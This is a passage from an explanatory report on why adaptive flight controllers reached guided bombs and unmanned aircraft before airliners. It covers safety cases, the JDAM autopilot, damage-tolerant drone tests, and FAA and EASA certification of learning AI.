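However, software cannot check every assumption. Also in 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched and climbed erratically after a motion-sensing unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The unit's designers had assumed that no more than one would be faulty. Rushby points out that software could not feasibly have monitored this assumption directly, because it cannot always tell which components are faulty.

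A monitor can also act when it shouldn't. In 1997, software on an American Airlines A300 treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the flight displays. The roll rate was real, and the pilots lost those displays while trying to recover from an upset.

Rushby gives a formula for this risk that shows how good a monitor would have to be. Suppose one flight in ten million needs the adaptive controller, and the controller saves the aircraft every time. If every mistaken switch to the controller destroys a healthy aircraft, a monitor that makes more than one such mistake in ten million flights will cause more crashes than it prevents. If only one mistaken switch in a hundred causes a crash, the limit rises to one mistake in 100,000 flights. By Rushby's rough estimate in 2011, aircraft software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. If every mistaken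 switch causes a crash, a monitor of ordinary quality might therefore cause at least as many crashes as it prevents.

He hopes to do better with monitors so simple that they may contain no faults. Engineers would estimate the probability that a monitor is perfect, meaning it will never fail however long it is used. But he thinks the most likely flaw is in the safety case itself, in which case even a perfect monitor would check the wrong assumption.

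### The York study

The US Air Force's European research office paid the University of York to review the rules for clearing flight control software and outline a safety case for adaptive systems. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) concentrates on British defence standards, partly because these allow developers to make unusual arguments. It leaves a fuller treatment of DO-178 and the American military standard to a later phase.

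The York group found very few results on the safety of adaptive systems, the most mature of them on neural networks, and no safety case for an adaptive flight controller. Engineers normally create a safety-case template by generalising from successful cases, but the group had to work from first principles and thought it "highly improbable" that all their proposals would last. They were less hopeful than Rushby about formal methods, because it is hard to build a mathematical model that closely matches both an adaptive system and its surroundings. They preferred arguments about the product itself, including limits and safety monitors.

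The group separates a network's engine from the rules it has learned. The engine is ordinary code that applies the rules, and developers could verify it to Level A, but this would not show whether the rules are safe. Alexander and colleagues suggest defining adaptive systems as those for which a conventional safety argument could be misleading.

Their outline divides an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. An adaptive controller is worth having if it makes some of the unsafe behaviour safe without adding risk elsewhere. A developer would then choose how to argue each point:

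| Question | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the risk acceptable? | The aircraft is at least as safe as with a conventional controller | The risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| How do engineers check the controller? | They compare it with a conventional controller | They show that it handles well enough by itself |
| What keeps it within limits? | Its own design | A separate monitor |
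| When does it adapt? | During development | In flight |
| How does it deal with damage? | It detects the change and switches mode | It keeps correcting errors without detecting the change |

Comparison with a conventional controller is useful only where that controller is safe. Where damage makes it unsafe, engineers would have to rely on simulations and argue that the damage they simulated was realistic and severe enough. The group also warned that limits on individual control surfaces might prevent a recovery, so they preferred limits on the aircraft's motion. But they did not know how well software could predict that motion, and asked NASA for guidance.

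The outline is weakest in the argument that matters most to an authority, that the aircraft is at least as safe. This argument rests on the assumption that the features meant to handle damage cannot endanger an undamaged aircraft. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that the developer should perhaps have to prove this.

### Networks with readable rules

At York, Zeshan Kurd, Tim Kelly and Jim Austin had already worked on networks that stored what they learned as if-then rules, which engineers could read and restrict. For example, a rule for a roll controller might add between 0 and 2 degrees of aileron if airspeed is low and the aircraft responds weakly. A reviewer can check this rule much more easily than a list of weights.

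Alexander and colleagues report that the method produced evidence for a safety case as the network learned. It guaranteed only that the network's behaviour would stay within limits. This is useful if every output within those limits is safe, but it does not show that the network will produce the right one.

One of the York researchers had also seen a proposal for a fuel gauge that used a neural network. Engineers would control its training statistically to put an upper limit on the error, which they could do because they can measure how much fuel is in the tank. They would have no such measurement to train against for a wing with unforeseen damage.

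### A safety case for a small correction

A safety case is easier to make for a controller with little authority. Suppose a conventional controller flies the aircraft, and a network adds at most 2 degrees of aileron in either direction to make the roll response more consistent. As in the earlier example, the two ailerons together produce a roll acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared per degree of movement, and they can move 15 degrees either way. Rushby says an automatic switch after damage is impossible to certify. He finds adaptation within a conventional controller's limits more attractive, partly because the conventional controller would have to be safe but would not have to perform well.

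The main claim would be that the network does not make a loss of roll control more likely. It rests on four smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The correction never exceeds 2 degrees | Level A tests of the limiter and a proof covering every input | Strong, because the limiter is a few lines of ordinary code |
| The conventional controller can overcome a correction stuck at its limit | Simulations and flight tests with deliberate hardovers | Strong for a healthy aircraft, which has 13 degrees of aileron left |
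| No changing correction within the limit makes the aircraft hard to fly | Tests with many pilots in simulators and in flight | **Weakest claim** |
| A monitor disconnects the network if the ailerons or sensors fail | Tests with simulated failures | Moderate, because software cannot detect every failure |

The third claim has to cover everything the network might learn and every way a pilot might react. Without damping or conventional feedback, the correction would roll the aircraft about 13 degrees each way if it swung smoothly between its limits every five seconds. Damping and feedback would reduce the motion, but a pilot's badly timed inputs could increase it. On the F-15, the safety monitors did not stop the roll oscillation that the network helped cause.

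Engineers could strengthen this claim by treating the correction as an unknown disturbance of up to 20 degrees per second squared. They could then prove a bound on the aircraft's motion that holds whatever the network has learned, but the proof would not cover the pilot's response. They could also reduce the limit to half a degree, which would cut the swing to about 3 degrees.

A smaller limit also makes the network less useful. Even with a 2-degree limit, it could fully cancel the push from a jammed aileron only if the aileron had stuck within 2 degrees of neutral. The safety case is plausible for a network that improves the handling of a healthy aircraft, but it cannot justify one with enough authority to rescue a badly damaged aircraft.

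The pilot also has to understand what the network is doing. Holloway and Johnson, in *How Past Loss of Control Accidents May Inform Safety Cases*, concluded from five airline accidents that a safety case for an advanced controller must show that pilots have adequate information about the controller, and that the controller receives accurate and timely information about the condition of the aircraft's systems. In this example, the pilot would at least need to know when the correction had reached its limit or the monitor had disconnected it.

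### Arguments that are convincing but wrong

A safety case can be well written and still be wrong. Rushby notes that after a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. He also mentions that John Knight of the University of Virginia found flaws in several example cases. A large case is hard to check by reading, and a novel one lacks the collective scrutiny that goes into a standard.

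Rushby proposes checking the logic of a safety case by computer. Some supporters of safety cases think formal logic is a poor fit because certification depends on judgement. He replies that the doubts in a safety case are mostly about facts, which engineers can write down as assumptions. The computer can then check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, leaving experts to judge whether they are true.

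Rushby tried this on two computers that perform the same calculation and report a fault if their answers differ. The argument that this catches errors looks simple, but the software found cases in which it failed until he added three assumptions:

- If both computers are faulty, they give different answers.
- If they receive different inputs, they give different answers.
- If they receive the same input, it is correct.

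A reader might easily have missed one of these. Similarly, software could check that the four claims about the roll correction support the main claim, but it could not establish that pilots will find the aircraft easy to fly.

Following DO-178 does not prove safety either. Jacklin points out that DO-178B has no measure of whether a developer's plans are adequate, and lists a certification case among the things adaptive control needs. The A340 and 777 incidents both involved certified software, and Rushby asks how such gross errors could have passed. DO-178's long record is still an advantage for conventional software, but neither DO-178 nor the safety case has such a record with adaptive controllers.

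## Why did guided bombs and unmanned aircraft get adaptive control first?

In 2007 an adaptive autopilot went into production on the 500-pound version of the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an American kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The F-111 had self-adjusting gains decades earlier, but the JDAM autopilot came from the same line of research as the neural-network controller on the X-36.

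According to Air Force Materiel Command, the Air Force saw the need for JDAM, a precision weapon that works in any weather, when it reviewed the war in Iraq in 1991. JDAM is a kit that gives a bomb a new tail with movable fins, inertial sensors and a satellite navigation receiver. A bomb fitted with the kit can reach a target about 15 nautical miles away.

### One kit for many bombs

A 2008 briefing hosted by NDIA, an American defence industry association, lists four bomb bodies for JDAM, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds, and ten types of aircraft that could drop them. The bodies differ in shape and weight, so an autopilot tuned for one may not suit another.

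A bomb's stability depends on its centre of pressure, the point where the force of the air effectively acts. Suppose this point is 10 centimetres behind the centre of mass. If a gust tilts the bomb, the force then turns the nose back towards the direction of flight. A new nose that moves the centre of pressure forward by 5 centimetres halves this turning effect. A 15-centimetre shift reverses it, and the bomb tends to tumble unless the autopilot stops it. Engineers would normally test each new shape in a wind tunnel to measure the change, and then retune the autopilot's gains.

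In *Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles* (2020), Raytheon engineers Fisher and Ridgely make the economic case for avoiding this work on missiles. They explain that a weapon that flies only once cannot carry the best components or spare ones, and that manufacturers want to do less testing before production. Meanwhile, processors keep getting cheaper.

They also ask whether a more robust fixed controller could replace an adaptive one. In their example, a fixed controller that tolerated a given shift in the centre of pressure responded much more slowly than one designed for the expected airframe, but the faster controller became unstable with the same shift. With adaptation added, the faster controller kept its speed and tolerated more error. This advantage appeared at high speed in dense air. Where the aerodynamic forces are weaker, a fixed controller may already be robust enough.

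Missiles also make adaptive control difficult. To climb, a missile with tail fins first pushes its tail down, so the whole missile briefly accelerates downwards. It accelerates upwards only after its nose has risen and its body produces enough lift. The initial downward movement can cause a learning rule that compares this acceleration with a reference model to adjust the controller wrongly. Engineers can instead calculate the acceleration at a point further forward, where the movement starts in the right direction. But in one of Fisher and Ridgely's simulations, the acceleration at that point followed the reference model while the missile itself oscillated badly.

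### Adding a correction to an ordinary autopilot

Boeing's engineers kept a conventional autopilot and added an adaptive part. In the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Robust Adaptive Control for the Joint Direct Attack Munition*, Wise and Lavretsky of Boeing describe the arrangement. Both parts receive the same measurements, and the fins receive the sum of their commands:

fin command = conventional command + adaptive correction

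The pitch example from the stability proof shows why this helps. Suppose engineers expect the bomb to follow the same equation, *x*′ = *x* + *u*, where *u* is now the fin command, and they give the conventional autopilot the fixed gain of 3 that matches the reference model.

Now a new nose makes the bomb less stable, so that *x*′ = 2*x* + *u*. With the conventional autopilot alone, the bomb remains stable but settles half as fast and reaches twice the intended pitch rate. The adaptive part adds −*θx*, where *θ* changes by the same rule as the gain in the proof. *θ* has to rise from zero to only 1, whereas the gain in the proof had to rise from zero to 3. The proven limit on the tracking error therefore falls from 3/√*g* to 1/√*g*. Engineers can get the same guarantee with a ninth of the adaptation gain *g*, so the system can tolerate more delay.

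If the bomb matches the model exactly, there is no tracking error and *θ* stays at zero. The bomb then flies on the conventional autopilot, which engineers can test by ordinary methods. Wise and Lavretsky describe a similar principle for Laser JDAM, a version of JDAM that can follow a laser spot on a moving target. Its adaptive part engages only when the weapon begins to deviate from its nominal behaviour.

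### From test drops to production

In 2000, Calise, who had worked on the X-36 controller, presented an adaptive autopilot for a family of guided munitions with Sharma and Corban. Corban was the chief technology officer of Guided Systems Technologies, a small company in Georgia. According to its *Company Profile*, the first JDAM flight test took place in 2001, with the Air Force, Boeing and Georgia Tech as partners, and production on the 500-pound bomb began in 2007. In 2006, Sharma, Lavretsky and Wise published a paper on applying and flight-testing the autopilot.

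Laser JDAM has a sensor that changes the shape of the bomb's nose and a strapped-on cable that runs from the sensor to the tail. Wise and Lavretsky report that adaptive control allowed Boeing to develop and test this version without expensive wind-tunnel tests. The Air Force ordered 600 kits for $28 million in May 2007, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and Boeing completed acceptance drops from two types of fighter in March 2008. The Air Force later used the 500-pound version in combat.

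The evidence differs from one member of the family to another:

| Weapon | Evidence about its autopilot | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 500-pound JDAM | Boeing's engineers and Guided Systems Technologies describe it as adaptive | Adaptive version in production from 2007 |
| 500-pound Laser JDAM | Boeing's engineers describe it as adaptive | In production, used in combat |
| 2,000-pound JDAM with the MK-84 bomb | Boeing's engineers list it among their uses of adaptive methods | Weapon in service, adaptive production unconfirmed |
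| JDAM Long Range | Boeing's announcement does not describe it | Cleared for initial production in 2026 |

As the last row shows, the JDAM name covers very different weapons. Bishop (2026) reports for Boeing in *JDAM Long Range enters initial production* that the new version can carry a 500-pound payload more than 300 nautical miles. It may not use the same autopilot as a bomb that glides for 15 nautical miles.

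### How much did adaptation help?

Wise and Lavretsky write that errors in the expected aerodynamics or weight can significantly degrade accuracy, and that the adaptive autopilot handles these errors. They do not compare miss distances with adaptation on and off. The 2008 briefing gives an accuracy of better than 5 metres for JDAM, and 6 metres for Laser JDAM against a target moving at 70 miles per hour. Those figures combine errors from navigation, the laser sensor and the autopilot, so they do not show how much adaptation contributed.

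Official reports show that JDAM succeeded, but not how much its autopilot contributed. The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) stated in its final acquisition report that the programme continually met its reliability requirements and had no history of cost growth. The claims about adaptation come from Boeing and Guided Systems Technologies, which both had an interest in its success. The claims may still be right, since Boeing would have had little reason to put a useless addition into production, but the size of the benefit remains unknown.

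Raytheon's tests give some outside support for the general method. Fisher and Ridgely's team deliberately designed a missile's controller for the wrong airframe, with the centre of pressure too far back. On some flights, the missile made pre-programmed manoeuvres first without adaptation and then with it. The controller found accurate values when the missile moved enough for it to learn. Guided flights were harder because the commands hardly changed until the final turn towards the target, so the controller needed a high adaptation gain to learn in time. In simulations with randomly varied errors, the fixed controller lost stability in some runs at high speed, while the adaptive one remained stable in all of them.

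Adaptation did not end the need for retuning. In 2015 the U.S. Air Force planned to fit JDAM to another bomb body, the BLU-113, and its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) includes separate flight software for it "with modified autopilot". Engineers have also tried to reduce the work of retuning without any learning in flight. *Automated Gain-Scheduling Approach for Three-Loop Autopilot* (Bryson and Gruenwald, 2022) describes an Army method that streamlines the tuning of gain schedules for guided projectiles.

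### The X-45A

Boeing also worked on adaptive control for the X-45A, an experimental unmanned combat aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, began the project. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS* records that the first of two aircraft flew in May 2002 and that one of them hit a ground target with an unarmed guided weapon in April 2004.

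These achievements probably did not involve adaptive control, as Boeing most likely designed and simulated an adaptive controller for the X-45A but did not fly it. Boeing's engineers list the aircraft among the applications of adaptive control, but the outline in Wise and Lavretsky's *Robust and Adaptive Control Theory Workshop* identifies only non-adaptive controllers as "flown on X-45A" and includes the adaptive controller as a design example. A chart in Hovakimyan's *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications* (2012), adapted from one by Wise, has the label "evaluated in flight sim environment", which probably refers to the X-45.

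The successor programme, J-UCAS, was to continue with a new aircraft, the X-45C. Defense Industry Daily's *Ride on the Ray* reports that the programme effectively ended in 2006 and that Boeing later revived the X-45C with its own money as the Phantom Ray. The end of J-UCAS closed the most obvious route into service for Boeing's adaptive work on the X-45.

### Landing with part of a wing missing

Athena Technologies, a small maker of autopilots for unmanned aircraft, tested adaptive control on an aircraft with real structural damage. The aircraft was a small jet-powered model of the F/A-18 fighter that could take off, fly and land by itself. On 18 April 2007, it released its right aileron in flight, and the controller recovered and landed it. Flight International reported that this first demonstration covered only lateral control.

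Rockwell Collins bought Athena in April 2008, and the team made two more flights that month with DARPA's support. Gavrilets (2008), in *Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft*, reports that the aircraft lost 41 and 60 percent of the right wing's area moment in these flights. This measure multiplies each piece of wing area by its distance from the wing's root, so area near the tip counts for more. A rectangular wing would lose 60 percent of its area moment if it lost the outer 37 percent of its area. A Collins Aerospace press release described the second loss as almost 60 percent of the wing, which probably overstates it. The damage was still severe and included the loss of the aileron.

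The controller had two adaptive parts:

1. The first changed the angle at which the whole aircraft met the air, so that the fuselage and remaining surfaces helped to balance the missing lift. It was meant to restore control in about a second.
2. The second was a model reference adaptive controller, which raised the gains until the aircraft responded more like the undamaged one. This took about a minute.

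After the larger loss, the surfaces controlling roll reached their limit, and the first part relieved them. When the team later switched this part off briefly, the aircraft rolled to 90 degrees of bank and lost height, and the team had to switch it back on to save the aircraft. The second part raised the gain by 40 percent, and the typical roll error fell from 4.1 to 2.4 degrees. The aircraft then landed by itself, less than a metre to the side of its planned path in the last part of the approach.

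Switching each part off and on during one flight gives better evidence than a successful landing, but the two roll measurements came about three minutes apart, so wind could explain some of the difference. The test also compared the controller with an incomplete version of itself, not with the best conventional design. A stored gain 40 percent higher might have worked as well in roll, but engineers would have had to prepare it for that particular damage.

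Gavrilets also reports simulations with varied wind and turbulence, in which the aircraft survived every landing with 20 percent damage but only 90 percent of landings with 30 percent damage. One safe landing after a larger loss therefore does not prove that another would succeed.

DARPA (2008) announced that it hoped to move the technology quickly to an operational unmanned aircraft. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins reaches new heights in UAV damage tolerance flight testing* (2010) reports that Rockwell Collins flew the model again in the summer of 2010, this time removing parts of the fin and tailplane as well as the wing. FlightGlobal quoted Dave Vos of Rockwell Collins as promising operational use "shortly", on an aircraft he would not name. The system had been demonstrated successfully and there was a plan to field it, whereas the military had bought the adaptive JDAM in quantity.

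### Why the military could accept the risk

A bomb released at 500 knots covers 15 nautical miles in less than two minutes. In the earlier example of a faulty pitch-rate sensor, the gain took about 15 minutes to drift into instability, so the bomb would have hit the ground first. Engineers also do not need to consider months of learning history, because each bomb starts with the same stored settings and the impact destroys whatever it has learned.

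A bomb's flight is so short that each test drop covers its entire working life. Suppose the military would accept one control failure in 20 drops. Fifty-nine successful drops in a row would then give 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate was lower, provided the drops represented real conditions of use. No airliner manufacturer could fly enough hours to support the one-in-a-billion limit this way.

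Real programmes did not always make that many drops. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a plan for seven flight tests of the 2,000-pound Laser JDAM, beginning with two unarmed bombs. Seven successes alone would rule out only failure rates above about 35 percent, so the engineers would have needed simulation and experience with similar bombs to support a stronger claim.

American forces had used more than 19,000 JDAMs in combat by the 2008 briefing, but this added only limited experience with adaptive control. At two minutes each, 19,000 drops amount to about 630 hours of flight, and most of those bombs probably had no adaptive autopilot, since production of the adaptive version had begun only in 2007.

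Bombs and unmanned aircraft carry no people who could die if the controller fails, and a test range keeps most other people away. The military can also decide for itself whether the benefit justifies the risk of failure. If battle damage would otherwise destroy an unmanned aircraft, a controller that saves it nine times in ten is valuable.

A military customer can accept the loss of its own equipment, but a failed bomb can also harm people. A bomb that turned the wrong way just after release could endanger the crew that dropped it, and one that missed could kill people near the target who never agreed to the risk. Wise and Lavretsky include reducing such harm among JDAM's main objectives.

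### What carries over to civil aircraft

Some of the engineering would transfer to an airliner, but few of the conditions that made approval easier would:

| Advantage for bombs and unmanned aircraft | Would an airliner have it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody aboard | No, though a civil cargo drone would |
| Flights lasting minutes | No, but the software could erase what it had learned after each flight |
| Restricted airspace | Only during development |
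| Cheap, repeated tests to destruction | Only with scale models, whose results may not apply at full size |
| A customer that accepts the loss of the vehicle | No |
| A conventional autopilot beneath the adaptive part | Yes |

The last of these is the most useful, because an adaptive correction that stays near zero on a healthy aircraft leaves most of the flying to software that engineers know how to check. They would still need to show that turbulence, a faulty sensor or a pilot's reactions could not make the correction grow on a healthy aircraft. A bomb has no pilot, so experience with JDAM does not cover the oscillations between pilot and controller that appeared on the F-15 and F/A-18.

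Airliner manufacturers also have less commercial reason to use adaptive control. They develop few types and can spread the cost of wind-tunnel tests over hundreds of expensive aircraft. Adaptive control might save them some retuning when they change an aircraft's shape, but the benefit most often claimed for passengers is survival after damage. JDAM's adaptive autopilot corrects for differences in weight and shape on intact bombs, so its production record is not evidence that a similar controller could save a damaged airliner.

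## Why did civil authorities keep learning controllers out of airliners?

FAA regulations require a manufacturer to show that each system works as intended and creates no unacceptable hazard, whatever method the software uses. None of them bans adaptive flight controllers. Jacklin correctly wrote in 2008 that the FAA had certified no adaptive controller because nobody had settled how to certify one, but this doesn't explain why the question stayed open through five decades of research.

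### No accepted method

An applicant has to persuade the authority to accept its software, and DO-178 offered no established way to do that for settings learned in flight. Government-funded research described this gap but did not close it. Wilkinson and colleagues went through the DO-178 objectives for the FAA, but their report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy, so a manufacturer could use its suggestions but not cite them as an accepted method. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to plan research on certifying new technologies. The FAA's resulting *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing practices do not cover the part of machine learning that comes from data.

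The FAA can approve a new technology before a general method exists. It agrees on criteria with one manufacturer for one project, records them in an issue paper, and can later use the final conditions as a guide for other projects. But the manufacturer does not know at the start how much evidence it will need. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, describes uncertainty about acceptable methods as a barrier to bringing AI to market. An advisory committee had asked for the roadmap in 2022 because of this uncertainty.

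The missing method therefore explains high cost and commercial risk better than it explains a complete absence of approvals. It also applies more to learning in flight than to machine learning in general. The roadmap mentions ACAS X, the newest standard for equipment that warns pilots of an approaching collision. Its developers used machine learning to produce weighted risk models, which replaced logic engineers had worked out scenario by scenario. They finished the models on the ground, so testers could examine the same version that would fly.

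### The missing first case

Officials judge a certification plan partly by comparing it with earlier approved plans. Adaptive control had none, so the first plan would have to be approved without a precedent. Jacklin admitted that he could not say whether his own list of problem areas was complete, because no adaptive system had ever gone through the certification process.

Other technologies have escaped this circle, including expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1994 the FAA published a handbook chapter on the problems of certifying them. Wilkinson and colleagues report that aviation now uses them safely as assistants and advisers. They entered service in a role where a person could reject a bad answer.

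The FAA recommends a similar route for AI today, starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects and with small unmanned aircraft. For those aircraft, it suggests that Level D might be enough even for a system that could cause a loss of control. On an airliner, such a system would normally require Level A.

Adaptive flight control for airliners does not fit this route well, because rescuing a badly damaged aircraft takes far more authority than a low-risk function has. A small drone with a damage-tolerant autopilot, like the model F/A-18 that landed without part of its wing, looks like a better first case. Approving one would give officials some experience judging a learning controller, although the evidence would fall far short of what approval for an airliner would require.

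The lack of precedent made a first application expensive, but a manufacturer with a strong enough commercial reason could have paid for it.

### Who wanted one?

Airliners already carry spare computers, sensors and hydraulic systems to cope with the failures their designers expect. Gain schedules deal with changes in speed and altitude. If too many sensors or computers fail on a fly-by-wire airliner, the system can fall back on a simpler control law with gains that engineers chose beforehand. This leaves mostly rare structural damage and unusual combinations of failures for adaptation to handle.

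Even advocates believed that adaptation needed a special justification. Jacklin calls it good practice to use a non-adaptive controller if one performs acceptably, because engineers have proven ways to check its stability. Thompson and Welsh had given much the same advice after the X-15.

The FAA has asked about systems in which software monitors a complex controller and switches to a simpler backup: if the backup can guarantee safe performance, why not use it all the time? This is hard to answer for an undamaged airliner, because a conventional controller already flies it well. Advocates of adaptation can reply that the backup no longer guarantees safe performance after severe damage, but then adaptation would benefit only a very small number of flights.

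Researchers had plenty of interest in learning controllers. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a National Research Council survey of civil aeronautics that named intelligent and adaptive systems as one of five themes common to 51 high-priority research challenges. But being a research priority did not mean there was demand for a product, and Boeing's plans for neural-network controllers in the late 1990s did not start with airliners.

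All this evidence for weak demand is indirect, since manufacturers seldom publish their reasons for leaving something out of an aircraft. It is consistent with the faster adoption of adaptive control in guided bombs, where it saved money on testing.

### Rescues and accidents

A rough calculation shows how small the benefit could be and how easily faulty adaptation could cancel it. The rates below are hypothetical.

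Suppose an airline fleet flies 50 million hours a year. Once in every 100 million hours, an aircraft suffers damage that its ordinary controller cannot handle but an adaptive one might, and adaptation saves half of these aircraft. The fleet then has one such emergency every two years, and adaptation saves 25 aircraft per century. Meanwhile the learning software also runs on every healthy flight, where it can only do harm or nothing:

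| Healthy aircraft destroyed by faulty adaptation | Destroyed per century | Saved per century | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million hours | 500 | 25 | 475 more lost |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 50 | 25 | 25 more lost |
| 3 in a billion hours | 15 | 25 | 10 fewer lost |
| 1 in a billion hours | 5 | 25 | 20 fewer lost |

The top row uses Rushby's rough estimate of how often aircraft software might fail and assumes that every failure is fatal. The break-even point is five accidents in a billion hours. The fleet would have to fly 600 million hours, or 12 years, without such an accident to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was lower.

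In the third row, the controller saves more aircraft than it destroys, but it exceeds the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An authority applying that limit would have to reject it. The limit covers accidents that a system causes, and a manufacturer cannot subtract the accidents that the system prevents.

This may change slightly in Europe. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of a new concept paper on AI for comment. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blogger's summary of the draft, reports that a system that clearly makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, but never for the most catastrophic failures. An adaptive controller with full authority over an airliner would therefore not qualify.

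If the assumed rates are right, more people will die because that credit is refused. The argument for refusing it is that nobody knows whether the rates are right. If the damage occurs once in a billion hours instead of once in 100 million, adaptation saves only 2.5 aircraft per century, while the controller in the third row still destroys 15. A manufacturer has no good way to tell in advance which rate is correct, because the damage is so rare in either case.

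Other safety improvements, such as the better aircraft design that Rushby preferred, also reduce the benefit of adaptation. If a redesign prevented half of the damage in this example, adaptation would save 12.5 aircraft per century, but the risk to healthy aircraft would stay the same, so the third row would become a net loss.

Limiting the controller's authority also reduces the number of aircraft it can save. If a tight limit cut the share of damaged aircraft it saves from half to one in twenty, it would save 2.5 aircraft per century. A controller that exactly met the one-in-a-billion safety requirement would destroy 5 in the same period, so it would have to be at least twice as safe as required to be worth fitting. A tight limit on its authority might well make it that safe, but the benefit would then be at most one aircraft every 40 years.

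Keeping the learning controller disconnected until the aircraft is damaged would remove most of the risk it adds to normal flights, but would bring back the problem of certifying the switch that connects it.

These figures leave out any benefits from better handling on ordinary flights or cheaper development, which could matter more to a manufacturer than rare rescues. But these benefits would not help justify a catastrophic risk, since a conventional controller can provide acceptable handling without that risk.

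### Research flights without a certification plan

NASA's flights could not provide the missing certification precedent because its engineers sought only flight clearance and had no product to certify. The F/A-18 project came closest to addressing certification, and its research flights ended in January 2011.

In 2008, before those flights, Jacklin listed a certification plan or process guide among the things adaptive control lacked. Bhattacharyya and colleagues in 2015 and Wilkinson and colleagues in 2016 still found gaps in the process, so NASA's programmes had apparently not produced such a plan.

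Both the F-15 project and the Honeywell study were short of resources, which helps explain why work remained unfinished but does not prove that NASA stopped the flights for lack of money. It is also unclear whether more flights would have produced a plan, which would have needed a solution to the handling problems that simulation had missed.

### Refused, or never submitted?

Jacklin, and Wilkinson and colleagues, establish that there were no civil approvals of adaptive controllers up to 2016. This could be because authorities rejected applications or because they never received any. The two sources do not establish that the FAA refused an adaptive controller, or that any manufacturer submitted one.

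Even if a manufacturer had tried to certify a learning controller, the FAA might never have formally refused it. Companies discuss new designs with the FAA early, before they have invested in a full set of evidence. A manufacturer could learn at that stage how open-ended the work would be and quietly choose a conventional design. To outsiders, this would look the same as a lack of interest.

It is therefore safer to conclude that no adaptive controller had completed the civil process than that the authorities had kept one out. The authorities contributed by not defining what evidence would be enough. But manufacturers could see that an application would be expensive, its outcome uncertain and its benefit small. Those reasons are enough to explain why no controller had completed the process, even if the authorities never refused one.

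### The American position

The FAA now divides AI into two groups. "Learned AI" is fixed before it enters service, like the F-15's pre-trained network. "Learning AI" keeps changing in operation, like the network that replaced it. Because engineers cannot qualify every version of a learning system, the FAA says they will have to assure the learning itself.

The roadmap predicts that existing regulations will be adequate for learned AI, with new guidance on how to comply. It says learning AI may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. It calls assurance methods for learning AI "a lower priority" and predicts that they will remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. Methods for highly critical learned systems, however, might be possible in three to five years, according to the roadmap.

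The FAA has thus deferred learning in flight without prohibiting it. It might not count every adaptive controller as AI. The F-15's learning networks easily fit its definition, but a controller with one adjustable gain is closer to traditional control engineering. A manufacturer might avoid the AI label by using such a controller, but it would still have to explain how it had checked gain values that were set only after take-off.

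The roadmap also relies on ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that the American body SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are writing together. It is meant to give developers of trained models an agreed process, somewhat as DO-178 does for conventional code. The FAA describes the standard's scope as learned AI, which excludes controllers that learn in flight. In July 2024 the FAA listed the standard's completion date as to be determined.

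### The European position

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning. The paper is not binding, but applicants can learn from it what to expect.

The exclusion follows from EASA's proposed method, learning assurance. Developers have to show that their training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the trained model performs well on data it has not seen. An online-learning controller gets its training data during the flight, so developers have nothing to inspect until the aircraft is damaged, and by then the controller is already using what it has learned.

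EASA also restricts how critical a trained model may be. For supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, it will at first accept no item at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. For unsupervised learning, which uses examples without answers, it will accept only level D. An online-learning network for an airliner's primary flight controls would therefore be excluded both for learning online and for its criticality. A fixed network like the one NASA flew in 1999 would still be too critical if it had Level A control of the aircraft. EASA expects to revisit the restriction as it gains experience.

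The draft of Issue 03 extends the paper to reinforcement learning and to systems that act without direct human supervision. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. Reinforcement learning can take place entirely in simulation before approval, so including it does not by itself permit learning in flight. The controller tested on the Cessna Citation used reinforcement learning in flight, which is much harder to approve.

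Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the proposal deals with systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general standards to individual areas of aviation. It also plans to amend all the related certification specifications. Until it amends them, the European rules for airliners will contain no special provision for a controller that learns in flight.

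EASA has meanwhile been working on certification projects for particular products. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager thought an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. Approval would give later applicants an example of how to check a trained model that informs the pilot, but no example for software that changes how the aircraft responds to the controls.
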